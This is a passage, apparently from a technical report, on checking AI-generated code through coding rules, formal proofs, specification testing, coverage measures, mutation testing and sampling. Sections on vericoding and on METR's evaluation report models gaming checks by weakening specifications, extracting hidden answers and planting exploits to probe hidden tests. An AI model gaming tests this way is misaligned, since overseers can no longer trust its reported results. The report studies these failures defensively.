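| 50% | 2 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 10% | 10 | 0 | 8.3% |
| 1% | 100 | 0 | 49.7% |

A checker that is almost sound can be much worse than a sound one. If a checker stops 99% of bad artefacts and a weak generator keeps trying until something passes, about half of what passes will be wrong.

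Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a checker that rejects everything is sound. Accepting most of the good work as well is harder, and sound checkers usually reject some of it because they can't confirm that it's good.

### Coding rules

The weakest kind of automatic check looks for forbidden patterns in code. MISRA C and MISRA C++ are widely used sets of coding rules for safety-critical software. One MISRA C++ rule forbids automatic conversions between signed and unsigned numbers, which can silently change a value. A checker may catch every violation of such rules, but the rules have little to do with what the program is for.

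*Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Umer, 2025) compared C++ code from five online chatbots, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Umer asked each for a program that calculates checksums, short numbers that reveal whether data has changed in transit, and required full compliance with the MISRA C++ coding guidelines. None of the five programs complied. DeepSeek's had the fewest violations, 13, compared with 67 for the worst, but it was the only one that failed to compile.

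For *Comparative Analysis of the Commonly Used Code Generated by Large Language Models* (2026), Öztop tested six AI tools in December 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The harder of the two tasks was to implement COBS, an encoding that removes every zero byte from a message so that a zero can mark its end. Claude's programs averaged one MISRA C violation each, the fewest of any model, but only one of the three worked. ChatGPT's averaged 5.3 violations, and all three worked.

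Three programs per model are too few to rank the models. ChatGPT also added a decoder that nobody had requested, so it had more code that could break the rules. Claude's two failures both involved extra zeros in the output. If the zeros came at the end, they may have been end markers, and the ambiguous request would be partly at fault. Newer models may do better at both compliance and function, but no MISRA rule specifies what a COBS encoder should output, so a report with no MISRA violations cannot show that the encoder works.

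### Static analysis and comparison

A sound static analyser can prove that a whole class of error cannot occur, whatever the inputs. It can do this by calculating with ranges instead of single values. Suppose each altitude source in the altitude-hold routine can report values from −2,000 to 60,000 feet. The difference between two sources then lies between −62,000 and 62,000. If the programmer stores that difference in a 16-bit integer, which holds only −32,768 to 32,767, the analyser warns that it may overflow and produce a wrong value. With a 32-bit integer, the analyser can prove that this calculation will not overflow.

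The warning could be a false alarm, because some other part of the system may prevent the sources from ever differing that much. A sound analyser has to warn whenever it can't rule out an error. Many popular analysis tools aren't sound. They look for suspicious code and miss some errors in order to keep false alarms low. Even when a sound analyser proves there is no overflow, it doesn't prove that the autopilot disconnects at 200 feet.

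If an earlier version of the program exists and engineers trust it, they can check much more by comparing the two, as with the Bun port. Ordinary testing runs both versions on a selection of inputs and supports conclusions only about those inputs. Sometimes engineers can test every input. Two 16-bit altitudes make about 4.3 billion pairs, which a computer can try in minutes. But the routine also has to remember how long the sources have disagreed. If it reads them 20 times a second, one second of readings has 2⁶⁴⁰ possible histories. That is too many to test, so engineers would need a proof that the two versions always agree.

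### How a machine checks a proof

Full formal verification does not require an earlier version of the program. Someone writes a specification, which usually consists of preconditions that define the inputs the program must handle and postconditions that define what must be true of the result. The generator then supplies a program and a proof that the program meets the specification for every permitted input.

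Recent work with AI mostly uses Dafny, Verus and Lean. Dafny is a programming language with verification built in, and Verus adds verification to Rust. With both, the author writes hints such as loop invariants, which are facts that remain true each time a loop repeats. The tool turns the program and its specification into logical formulas, which an automatic solver tries to prove. Lean is a language for both programs and mathematics, in which the author usually builds the proof with commands called tactics.

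Suppose an engineer states as a theorem in Lean that if the two altitude sources differ by more than 200 feet for longer than one second, the routine disconnects the autopilot. An AI system might prove it by induction on the readings. It would first show that the timer is correct before any reading arrives. Then it would show that if the timer is correct after some number of readings, it is still correct after one more, because the next reading either extends the disagreement or ends it. These two steps cover sequences of readings of any length.

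Lean converts the tactics into a proof term, a record of every logical step. A comparatively small program called the kernel then checks each step against fixed rules. The AI system and the tactics do not need to be reliable, because the kernel rejects any term that contains an invalid step.

Several things still need trust:

- **The kernel.** A bug in it could let a false proof through. It is small enough for specialists to study closely, and they can also run the proof through a separately written checker.
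- **The axioms.** These are statements that Lean accepts without proof. A generator could add one that simply asserts the theorem, or leave a gap with Lean's placeholder for unfinished proofs, so someone has to check which assumptions the proof uses.
- **The theorem and its definitions.** If the definition of "disconnects" only covers switching on a warning light, the kernel will accept a proof about the light.
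- **Everything between the proof and the aeroplane.** The theorem concerns the routine as Lean represents it. The compiler, the processor and the sensors can all depart from that.

Users of Dafny and Verus also have to trust the solver and the translation into formulas, which together are much larger than Lean's kernel. A certified project may also have to qualify the checking tool, whichever of the three it uses.

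### How often AI can write verified code

The largest test of this ability is *A benchmark for vericoding* by Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025). Vericoding is their name for having AI write verified code from a formal specification. They collected 12,504 specifications from programming exercises, software documentation and earlier benchmarks, and tested models on the ones that passed their quality checks. Each model had to fill in the missing code and proof. If the verifier rejected the result, the model got the error messages and could try again, usually for a total of up to five attempts.

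| Language | Best single model | At least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 26.8% |

The last column gives the published headline figures, which count a task as solved if any of nine models solved it. This is fair with a sound checker, because an organisation can run all nine models and keep whichever proof passes. It would be misleading if nobody could tell which answer was right. The models don't need to agree, and if they share weaknesses, the organisation gets fewer finished programs but no more wrong ones.

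Bursuc and colleagues also had to stop models from passing by cheating. In Dafny and Verus, a model can make the verifier assume something false, from which any conclusion follows. It could also rewrite the postcondition so that every program satisfies it. The researchers searched the output for such tricks and prevented the models from changing the specification. An engineering team would need the same protections.

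These results are from 2025 models, and current models probably do better. On an older set of 782 tasks, in which models only had to get existing Dafny programs to verify, the best single result rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% in the 2025 study. Task size is a more lasting limitation. Most solutions needed fewer than 100 lines, and longer ones succeeded less often. The Bun port, at half a million lines, is far outside that range. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) also uses a benchmark closer to ordinary engineering, in which models complete and repair Lean proofs inside an existing code repository.

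### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 families of related results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a formal version in Lean. A company representative said that about half of the results were published without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, which relays reporting by Retraction Watch.

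OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day and revised 14 others. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related ones. In a Lean proof, the kernel would have rejected an invalid step like that. But these reports don't state whether the three manuscripts had Lean versions, so we can't tell from this episode how much safer the formalised results were. The 17 manuscripts withdrawn or revised, out of 722, amount to 2.4%, but this isn't an error rate because it counts only the problems OpenAI had found within a day, and some of the revisions concerned citations.

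To rely on a formalised result, a mathematician has to read the theorem and its definitions and check the axioms. When a result hasn't been formalised, someone has to follow the whole argument. If each family has one main result, specialists have to read about 216 unformalised arguments in full.

Formalising a proof takes extra work, though perhaps not a prohibitive amount. According to Mint, OpenAI said its model took about 88 hours to develop a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid motion, and 17 more to formalise and verify it. This is only one example, and the figures come from the company that sells the technology.

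Even a complete Lean proof establishes only that a theorem follows from its axioms, not that it is new. In August 2026 OpenAI released ten results from its Astra model, all with Lean proofs (The Next Web, *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*). Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

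Checking a proof automatically also doesn't make the argument understandable. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read one of the October papers on a problem he knew well. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it. A Lean proof could show that such a paper's theorem was true without helping him understand why. An engineer who has to change a routine two years after it was proven correct would have the same problem.

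### When the specification is wrong

Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list, but their specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A useless program that ignores its input and returns an empty list can be validly proved to meet this specification, because an empty list has no items out of order. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) use this example in *claimcheck*, a study of whether specifications mean what their authors intended.

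Repairing the specification takes more care than it might seem. For the input 3, 1, 1, the correct output is 1, 1, 3.

| The specification requires | A wrong output that still passes |
|---|---|
| Increasing order | An empty list |
| Increasing order and the same length as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| Both of those, and the same set of distinct values | 1, 3, 3 |
| Increasing order, and each value as often as in the input | None |

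A safety specification can fail in the same way. If it requires that the crew get a warning whenever the autopilot disconnects because of bad altitude data, a routine that never disconnects the autopilot satisfies it.

A specification that is too strong can reject correct programs. That wastes time, but the failed proof alerts someone to the problem. If the specification is too weak, incorrect programs can pass, and nobody has a reason to look again.

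People write faulty specifications too, but AI now writes many specifications as well as the code. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a small sample of tasks that models had solved, and judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% poorly translated from their sources. *AfterVibe* (2026) cites a finding that Dafny specifications often have the wrong meaning even though the verifier accepts them.

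*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on writing Verus specifications for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 77.8% right, followed by GPT-5.3 Codex at 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 51.1%. Three open models got between 21% and 26%, partly because many of their specifications didn't compile.

Writing the specification was often harder than writing the program. Among the problems for which GPT-5.3 Codex wrote a wrong specification, 187 had coding results, and the model had solved 153 of those in ordinary Python. So a model's skill at coding is a poor guide to whether it can specify what the code should do.

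An AI system that can see the code may copy the code's mistakes into the specification. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, using 1,403 C programs, 903 of them wrong. They gave models the requirement and the program without saying whether the program was correct. A wrong program should fail verification against a faithful specification, but sometimes it passed because the specification was too weak to expose the bug or described what the faulty code did. For example, if an altitude routine disconnects at 2,000 feet by mistake, a model might write 2,000 into the specification, and the faulty code would then match it.

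The verifier needs loop invariants, which depend on how the code works, so hiding the code from the model isn't a complete solution. Wang and colleagues had the model derive the preconditions and postconditions from the requirement alone before it saw the program, but they report that more elaborate prompting like this did not fully solve the problem. A stricter arrangement would lock those conditions before the code is written and let the generator add only the invariants.

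### Testing a specification

Engineers can test a specification on examples, much as they test a program. Agarwal and colleagues used valid and invalid inputs, and correct and wrong outputs. A good specification accepts the valid inputs and correct outputs and rejects the rest. Many of the bad examples came from contestants who had tried to break one another's programs.

Without those bad examples, using only valid inputs and correct outputs, GPT-5.3 Codex would have scored 76.6% instead of 57.8%. The tests for the altitude routine should therefore include behaviour that the specification must reject, such as staying connected after two seconds of a 300-foot disagreement.

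Specifications are statements in logic, which a computer can't always run. Agarwal and colleagues extended Verus so that it could turn more of them into executable code. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes another method, which turns each test case into a small theorem for Lean to prove. Either way, the test cases are only a partial specification and can miss the same case that the specification's author missed.

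Testing whether the specification accepts bad programs also helps. Amster and colleagues describe an earlier system, AlphaVerus, that tries to satisfy a specification with a trivial program, such as one that returns an empty list. Other researchers have made faulty versions of a correct program and counted how many the specification rejects.

Asking an AI model whether the specification matches the requirement is easier but less dependable. When GPT-5.3 Codex judged its own specifications, it approved 49 of the 191 that the tests had shown to be wrong. One possible reason is that having just read "sort a list" biases a model toward reading the specification as a description of sorting.

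Amster and colleagues tried to prevent this by having one model translate the specification into English without seeing the requirement and a second model compare the translation with the requirement. In one example, the requirement was to remove the front element of an array. The translation said that the result contained everything except the last element, which exposed the mistake.

On a benchmark of 3,234 pairs in four formal languages, the method was scored by averaging the share of faithful specifications it accepted and the share of faulty ones it caught. It scored between 88% and 93%, depending on the language, compared with 80% to 84% for a model that was simply given both texts. Much of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. On Lean, the method caught 88.4% of faulty specifications, fewer than the 95.9% caught by a single model with the same list of hints. For assurance,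 missing a faulty specification is usually a worse error than a false alarm. With the strongest model tested, a variant that also showed the second model the specification had almost no advantage over the single model with hints.

*Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (2026) proposes splitting the requirement into parts and linking each one to the clause that expresses it. When a test fails, the system repairs the responsible clause. The links would also help a human reviewer, who could quickly see that no clause covers a dead sensor.

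A person should still read the specification. If the proof is sound, an engineer with ten hours to review the altitude routine would do better to spend most of them on the specification, its definitions and the examples it rejects than on the proven code. An organisation can record that the engineer approved the specification, but Tan warns that approval doesn't prove the specification matches what was intended.

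Tan also cites Zave and Jackson's older argument that a specification satisfies a requirement only when combined with knowledge about the world. For example, an engineer has to learn about ice on the altitude sensors from a source other than the proof.

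## What does test coverage show?

Few programs have been proved correct, so most software assurance still depends on running the program on selected inputs. A project can run thousands of tests and miss an input that makes the program fail. Coverage measures give some idea of what the tests leave out.

Requirements coverage is the share of requirements that have adequate tests. For the altitude-hold routine, engineers would check that each requirement has tests for ordinary values and for abnormal ones, such as a reading that a working sensor would never send. Structural coverage is the share of the code that the tests exercise. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains how aviation developers use both. They write tests from the requirements, check that every requirement has some, and then identify which parts of the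 code those tests never ran.

Code that never ran during testing may mean that someone forgot a test or failed to write down a requirement, or the code may do something nobody wanted. The last possibility matters with AI generators because they can add unrequested functions, as ChatGPT did when it added a decoder in Öztop's comparison of AI tools. Tests based on the requirements would not have run the decoder, so a structural coverage report would have exposed it.

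Coverage stops revealing gaps if the tests are derived from the code. An engineer who tells a generator to raise coverage to 100% may get tests for the decoder, and the coverage report will then show no gap. Hayhurst and colleagues advise developers to find out why code was not exercised and to base any additional tests on requirements.

### Modified condition/decision coverage

Aviation's software guidelines require more structural coverage as the criticality level rises. At Level C, the tests must run every statement. At Level B, they must also make every decision, such as the expression in an "if" statement, come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires evidence that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

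Suppose the altitude-hold routine can continue on one altitude source after the other fails. The code switches to single-source operation when "A and (B or C)" is true. A means the mode is engaged, B means source 1 has failed, and C means source 2 has failed. Four tests are enough for MC/DC. In the table, TTF means A and B are true and C is false.

| Test | Result of the code, "A and (B or C)" | Result of "A and exactly one of B and C" |
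|---|---|---|
| TTF | True | True |
| FTF | False | False |
| TFF | False | False |
| TFT | True | True |
| TTT (not needed for MC/DC) | True | False |

TTF and FTF differ only in A, and the code gives different results for them, so A has an effect of its own. Comparing TTF with TFF shows the same for B, and comparing TFT with TFF shows the same for C.

MC/DC generally needs at least *n* + 1 tests for a decision with *n* conditions, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. Hayhurst and colleagues report that the software in five Level A avionics units had two expressions with 36 or more conditions. Testing every combination of 36 conditions at 100 tests a second would take almost 22 years. MC/DC needs 37 tests, or as few as 12 under a looser version. *Modified Condition/Decision Coverage in the GNU Compiler Collection* (2025) describes the looser version as generally just as good at finding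 defects. GCC, a widely used free compiler, has included it since 2024, so measuring MC/DC need not be expensive.

Now suppose the requirement was "A and exactly one of B and C". The code is wrong, but all four tests pass because none of them covers the case where A, B and C are all true (TTT). In that case both sources have failed, and the routine switches to single-source operation with no working source. Hayhurst and colleagues point out that only a test with both inputs true can distinguish "or" from "exactly one", and MC/DC does not require that test for an "or".

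A tester working from the requirement would probably try two failed sources, because the words "exactly one" raise the question of what happens when two fail. But an MC/DC score of 100% does not show that anyone ran that test.

The way a programmer lays out the code also affects how many tests MC/DC requires, even when the program behaves the same. If one line stores the result of "B or C" as X and the next computes "A and X", the tests TTF, TFF and FFT achieve 100% MC/DC on both lines. That is fewer tests than the single expression needs, and none of them covers a failure of source 2 while the mode is engaged.

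### When the same system writes the code and the tests

The defect at TTT could easily come from ambiguous English in the requirement. Suppose the requirement reads "if one altitude source has failed, continue on the other". A generator might take "one" to mean "at least one" and write "or". If the same generator then writes the tests, it may well include the case where both sources have failed, with "continue" as the expected result. That test would pass, and even testing all eight combinations would not reveal the defect, because the expected result is based on the same misreading as the code.

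Expected results can also come directly from the code. Hayhurst and colleagues warn that people who write tests from code tend to treat its outputs as correct. Such tests can show when a later change alters the program's behaviour, but not that the original behaviour was right.

Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, measured how well AI-written tests find faults in AI-written code. Five models wrote programs for tasks from four benchmarks, and the researchers found the faulty ones by comparing their outputs with those of a reference program. They counted a fault as triggered if a test made the program give a wrong output, and as detected only if the test also reported that output as wrong. Test suites chosen for high statement coverage, branch coverage or mutation score (explained below) triggered 32–39% of the faults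 on average and detected about 1–2%.

The test suites failed to report more than nine in ten of the faults they triggered. The researchers discarded 43,272 of 73,785 faulty programs as too easy to catch and then kept only the hardest fault for each task, so the detection rate is not typical of all faults. This selection better explains why the tests triggered so few faults than why they detected almost none of those they triggered. The researchers attribute the missed detections mainly to wrong expected results.

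When a model worked out the expected results from the task description without seeing the code, fault detection improved by about 6.6% on average, which presumably means percentage points. Separating the tests from the code is worthwhile, but on this evidence it leaves most of the hard faults undetected. Several of the models were small, low-cost versions, and stronger ones may do better.

Coverage might still help an organisation tell a good AI-written test suite from a poor one. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, examined this using 101,123 tests that 11 models wrote for 318 Java methods. Each method had one version with a real bug and one with the bug fixed. When the models worked from the fixed version, coverage was useful for comparing models. Among suites written by a single model, coverage correlated only weakly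 with bug detection, typically below 0.2. Coverage became unreliable when the code could already contain the bug.

An organisation that uses one generator, on code that nobody has checked, therefore learns little from a high coverage score. A large number of tests is not very informative either. The correlation between the number of tests and the mutation score was close to zero, and an AI system can add another hundred tests in minutes.

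It helps more to know which cases the tests leave out. Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, studied 14,320 tests that four models wrote for complex Java functions. About a fifth did not run successfully. The rest covered true-or-false inputs in more than 93% of the cases where they applied, but did much worse on unusual inputs:

| Input the tests should try | Share of applicable cases covered |
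|---|---|
| Missing value | 34.8% |
| Negative number | 23.8% |
| Empty value | 38.8% |

The tests also scored only 0.1 out of 1 on the blocks of code that handle errors. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that people's tests have long had the same bias towards normal conditions. This bias is bad for safety software, because a dead sensor may give the altitude routine a missing value.

### Planting faults to test the tests

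In mutation testing, engineers make small changes to a program and run its tests on each changed copy, called a mutant. The tests "kill" a mutant if they give a different result than on the original program, and a mutant that survives may point to a gap in the tests. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) defines the mutation score as the proportion of mutants killed, and explains that traditional tools make mutants by rule, for instance by replacing one arithmetic or comparison operator with another.

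A tool might change "more than 200 feet" in the altitude comparison to "200 feet or more". Tests at 199 and 201 feet give the same results for both versions, so the mutant survives unless there is also a test at exactly 200 feet.

Mutation testing can also reveal the gap that MC/DC left. If a tool changes "B or C" to "exactly one of B and C", the mutant passes all four MC/DC tests, and only a TTT test would kill it. An engineer who investigates the surviving mutant has to decide what should happen when both sources fail, and may then notice that the original code is wrong. But if a generator adds the TTT test and copies the expected result from the code, the mutation score goes up and corrected code would fail the new test.

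A test suite's mutation score, the share of deliberately planted faults it detects, may be a better guide to its effectiveness than coverage. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) cites research showing that tests which detect more planted faults also tend to detect more real ones, whereas coverage is only weakly related to effectiveness after controlling for the number of tests. For AI-written code, however, Hamidi and colleagues found that planted faults poorly represented the mistakes their models made, and that suites chosen by mutation score did about as well as those chosen by coverage.

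Mutation testing also starts from tests that the original program passes. Zhao and colleagues explain that this excludes any test that exposes an existing bug, because the program fails it. According to *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Meta's TestGen-LLM also rejects failing tests, accepting an AI-written test only if it builds, passes reliably and increases coverage. This is sensible if the aim is to protect working code from later changes. An organisation that used the same filter on new AI-written code would discard the tests that expose bugs, which are the ones it most needs.

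AI can also produce mutants that are harder for tests to catch. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, Kiele and Saad (2026) gave a model a problem, a correct solution and the existing tests, and asked it for a faulty version that would still pass. On two sets of programming exercises, 87.7% and 79.1% of the results passed all the existing tests but failed a fuller set, exposing gaps in the existing tests.

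The exercises came with a correct solution and a fuller set of tests to confirm each fault. A new engineering project would have neither, but engineers could still use mutants to look for particular weaknesses. Meta's ACH system generates mutants of a chosen kind and then writes tests to detect them. For the altitude routine, an engineer might ask for mutants that mishandle dead sensors, which AI-written tests seem likely to cover poorly.

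### How often tests misjudge solutions

Even tests that people wrote for real software can be a poor check on someone else's solution. The best evidence comes from benchmarks based on SWE-bench, the collection of open-source problem reports that Monperrus cited to show what coding agents can do. A model reads a report and changes the code without seeing the tests, and it succeeds if the changed code passes them.

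OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that engineers had already screened for faulty tests and problem descriptions. The auditors chose problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of the audited problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one set of tests required a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't include.

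Problems that a model often fails are more likely than others to have unfair tests, so 59.4% is too high an estimate for the whole benchmark. If none of the other 362 problems had a flaw, the overall rate would be about 16%. That is still high, given that three experts had independently reviewed every problem.

OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final judgment, confirming 200 as broken. Human engineers, five to a task, identified 249 as broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

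Most of the faults that OpenAI describes would make correct work fail. This wastes effort and makes models look worse than they are, so OpenAI has some incentive to find such faults. Tasks whose tests check too little are more worrying for assurance, because an incomplete solution can pass. The agent-assisted review put 4.1% of all tasks in this category, while the human reviewers put 9.4% there. The difference suggests that AI reviewers may be less likely than people to notice what a test leaves out, although the two groups also used the categories differently.

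The best model's score on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved all the sound tasks but none of the broken ones would have scored about 70%. The best model must therefore have passed at least roughly a third of the broken tasks. It may have guessed the missing details, benefited from weak tests, or seen the answers in training. OpenAI found that models had commonly seen the answers to SWE-bench Verified in training, and less commonly those to SWE-Bench Pro.

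### Passing by exploiting the test

A system can also pass a test without doing the work. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June and found that the model exploited the test environment in some runs. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. On another, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

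METR's estimate depended heavily on how it scored these runs:

| Treatment of detected exploitation | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. All three come from the same set of runs, yet the highest is at least 23 times the lowest. An automatic test that recorded only passes and failures would have produced the highest figure. Even the lowest may be too high, because METR could mark down only the exploitation it detected.

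GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of any public model METR had tested with the same agent software, so other models may do this less. METR also thinks the wording of instructions affects the rate. But an engineering team can't assume its own instructions are safe, and structural coverage would not necessarily reveal the problem. If a generator can read the acceptance tests for the altitude routine, it could write code that gives the right answers only at 199 and 201 feet, and the tests would pass with every line covered. A team can make this harder by keeping the acceptance tests where the generator cannot read or change them, and by testing the finished code on values the generator has not seen.

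### Coverage of a neural network

Structural coverage shows much less about a learned model, because one input can exercise almost all of its code. The program that runs a neural network multiplies the input by stored weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function and passes the output to the next layer, in much the same way for every input. If a network disconnected the autopilot correctly at 300 feet and wrongly at 100, the same lines of code would run both times.

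*DeepXplore* (2017) proposed measuring the activity of neurons, the individual computing units in a network:

neuron coverage = neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input / all neurons

If a set of test images activates five of a network's eight neurons, its neuron coverage is 62.5%. In one experiment, researchers ran ten randomly chosen inputs through each of 15 networks. Code coverage was 100% for every network, but neuron coverage ranged from 0.3% to 33.1%.

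This shows that code coverage is nearly useless for these networks, but it doesn't show that neuron coverage is a good replacement. In one experiment, the full test set of PDF files activated every neuron in the networks that classified the files as safe or malicious. *DeepXplore* still found hundreds of altered inputs on which the networks disagreed, so at least one of them must have been wrong each time. In another experiment, on handwritten digits, the researchers searched for disagreements with and without also trying to activate more neurons. Adding this goal produced more varied inputs in all three trials, but fewer disagreements. The researchers argue that variety matters more, since many disagreements can have the same cause.

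In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether increasing neuron coverage improves tests. They modified existing methods for generating misleading inputs so that the inputs would also activate more neurons. Higher neuron coverage led to fewer detected defects, less natural inputs, and network answers that were more biased towards particular categories. A team that used neuron coverage as a target could therefore end up with worse tests.

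Researchers had already proposed more detailed measures. One, described in *TensorFuzz* (2018), divides the range of values that each neuron produced in training into sections and counts how many the tests reach. Another, described in *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020), borrows from MC/DC and checks whether a change in one neuron's sign independently affects the sign of a neuron in the next layer. Usman, Sun and colleagues later built a tool that reports six such measures and tried it on several networks, including TaxiNet, a network for autonomous taxiing (*An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, 2022).

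More detail does not remove the basic difficulty, which is that a neuron usually has no requirement of its own. When tests miss a line of ordinary code, an engineer can look up the requirement that the line serves, or discover that there isn't one. When tests never activate a neuron, the engineer can't tell whether the tests lack an important case or the neuron doesn't matter.

### Coverage of operating conditions

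Testers can instead measure how much of the operational design domain they have covered, meaning the declared conditions under which a system is meant to work. Suppose a learned model finds the runway in images from a camera on the aeroplane. Its developers might describe the domain with six conditions (the values are illustrative):

| Condition | Values | Combinations so far |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Day, dusk, night | 3 |
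| Weather | Clear, rain, fog, snow | 12 |
| Runway surface | Dry, wet, snow-covered | 36 |
| Runway lights | On, off | 72 |
| Distance to runway | Five bands | 360 |
| Approach angle | Four bands | 1,440 |

A test set of 14,400 images would have ten for each combination if they were spread evenly, but images from ordinary flights would be spread unevenly. If one image in 500 shows snow at night, the set has about 29 such images for the 120 combinations that include both snow and night. At least 91 of those combinations would have no image, despite the size of the test set.

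Engineers can reduce the work by excluding impossible combinations, or by requiring only that every pair of values appears together in at least one image. Covering every pair could in principle take as few as 20 images. But the tests might then include snow at night, and unlit runways at night, without including an unlit runway on a snowy night.

Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning lists the completeness and representativeness of data among the main challenges it addresses. A complete data set includes all the conditions that matter, while a representative one includes them in realistic proportions. Adding hundreds of pictures of unlit, snowy runways to a set of runway images makes it more complete but less representative, because such runways would then be far more common in the tests than in service. A developer may need one test set to look for weaknesses in rare conditions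 and another to estimate how often the model fails in normal use.

EASA set these aims before it had settled how developers should show they had met them. It planned to complete its proposed methods using research and industry standards, particularly the results of MLEAP, an EU Horizon Europe project on approving machine-learning applications.

Any count of combinations depends on people first listing the right conditions. If nobody thought to include smoke from a fire near the airport, the developers could test all 1,440 combinations without a single smoky image.

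## How many outputs must be sampled, and what does the sample prove?

Testers sample the inputs to one program. An organisation can also sample artefacts, which works well when there are many of them and no automatic checker covers them.

Suppose a generator drafts 10,000 calculation sheets for an aircraft, each meant to show that one bracket or fastener can carry its loads. A sheet is defective if it violates its specification, for instance by leaving out a load case or mixing up units. Suppose also that an engineer needs half an hour to check each sheet. Checking them all would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years, while checking 299 would take about a month.

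### The rule of three

If a share *p* of the sheets is defective, a randomly chosen sheet is sound with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* such sheets are all sound with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After a clean sample, the team can rule out any defect rate that would have made such a result unlikely. The usual cut-off is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

If *n* randomly sampled sheets contain no defect, the defect rate is below about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, 2.996, rounded up. A 1% bound requires 299 clean sheets and a 0.1% bound requires 2,995, the same figures that Tan gives.

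The 95% describes how the method performs. If 1% or more of the sheets were defective, a sample of 299 would come out clean at most 5% of the time. The probability that this batch is below 1% also depends on what the team had reason to believe beforehand, so it need not be 95%. The guarantee no longer holds if the team keeps drawing samples until one is clean. A batch with 1% defective sheets has a 5% chance of passing once, but a 23% chance of passing at least once in five tries.

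The formula also assumes an unlimited number of sheets. With only 10,000, each sheet the team checks leaves fewer that could be defective. At 95% confidence, about 294 clean sheets would therefore rule out 100 or more defective ones, and about 2,588 would rule out ten or more. The formula gives larger sample sizes than these, so it errs on the safe side.

Finding no defects in a sample of 299 sheets is still compatible with almost 100 defective sheets in the batch. Even at a defect rate of 0.1%, a design that relies on 200 sheets has about an 18% chance of including at least one defective sheet, if the defects are independent.

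### Accepting a batch that contains some defects

A team that insists on a perfect sample will reject a lot of good work. In acceptance sampling, the team checks *n* items and accepts the batch if at most *c* of them are defective. The probability of acceptance is:

P(accept) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from 0 to c

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. If 0.1% of the sheets are defective, a plan with *n* = 628 and *c* = 2 has a 53.35% chance of sampling no defective sheets, a 33.54% chance of sampling one and a 10.52% chance of sampling two, so the team accepts the batch 97.4% of the time.

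| True defect rate | Accepts: 299 sheets, no defects allowed | Accepts: 628 sheets, up to two allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74.1% | 97.4% |
| 0.2% | 55.0% | 86.7% |
| 0.5% | 22.3% | 39.2% |
| 1% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2% | 0.2% | Under 0.1% |

Both plans give a batch with 1% defective sheets a 5% chance of being accepted. The smaller plan also rejects about a quarter of batches with only 0.1% defective sheets. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by Butler and Finelli of NASA, uses the standard names for these errors. The producer's risk is the chance of rejecting something good, and the consumer's risk is the chance of accepting something bad. At a fixed consumer's risk, an organisation can reduce the producer's risk only by checking more items.

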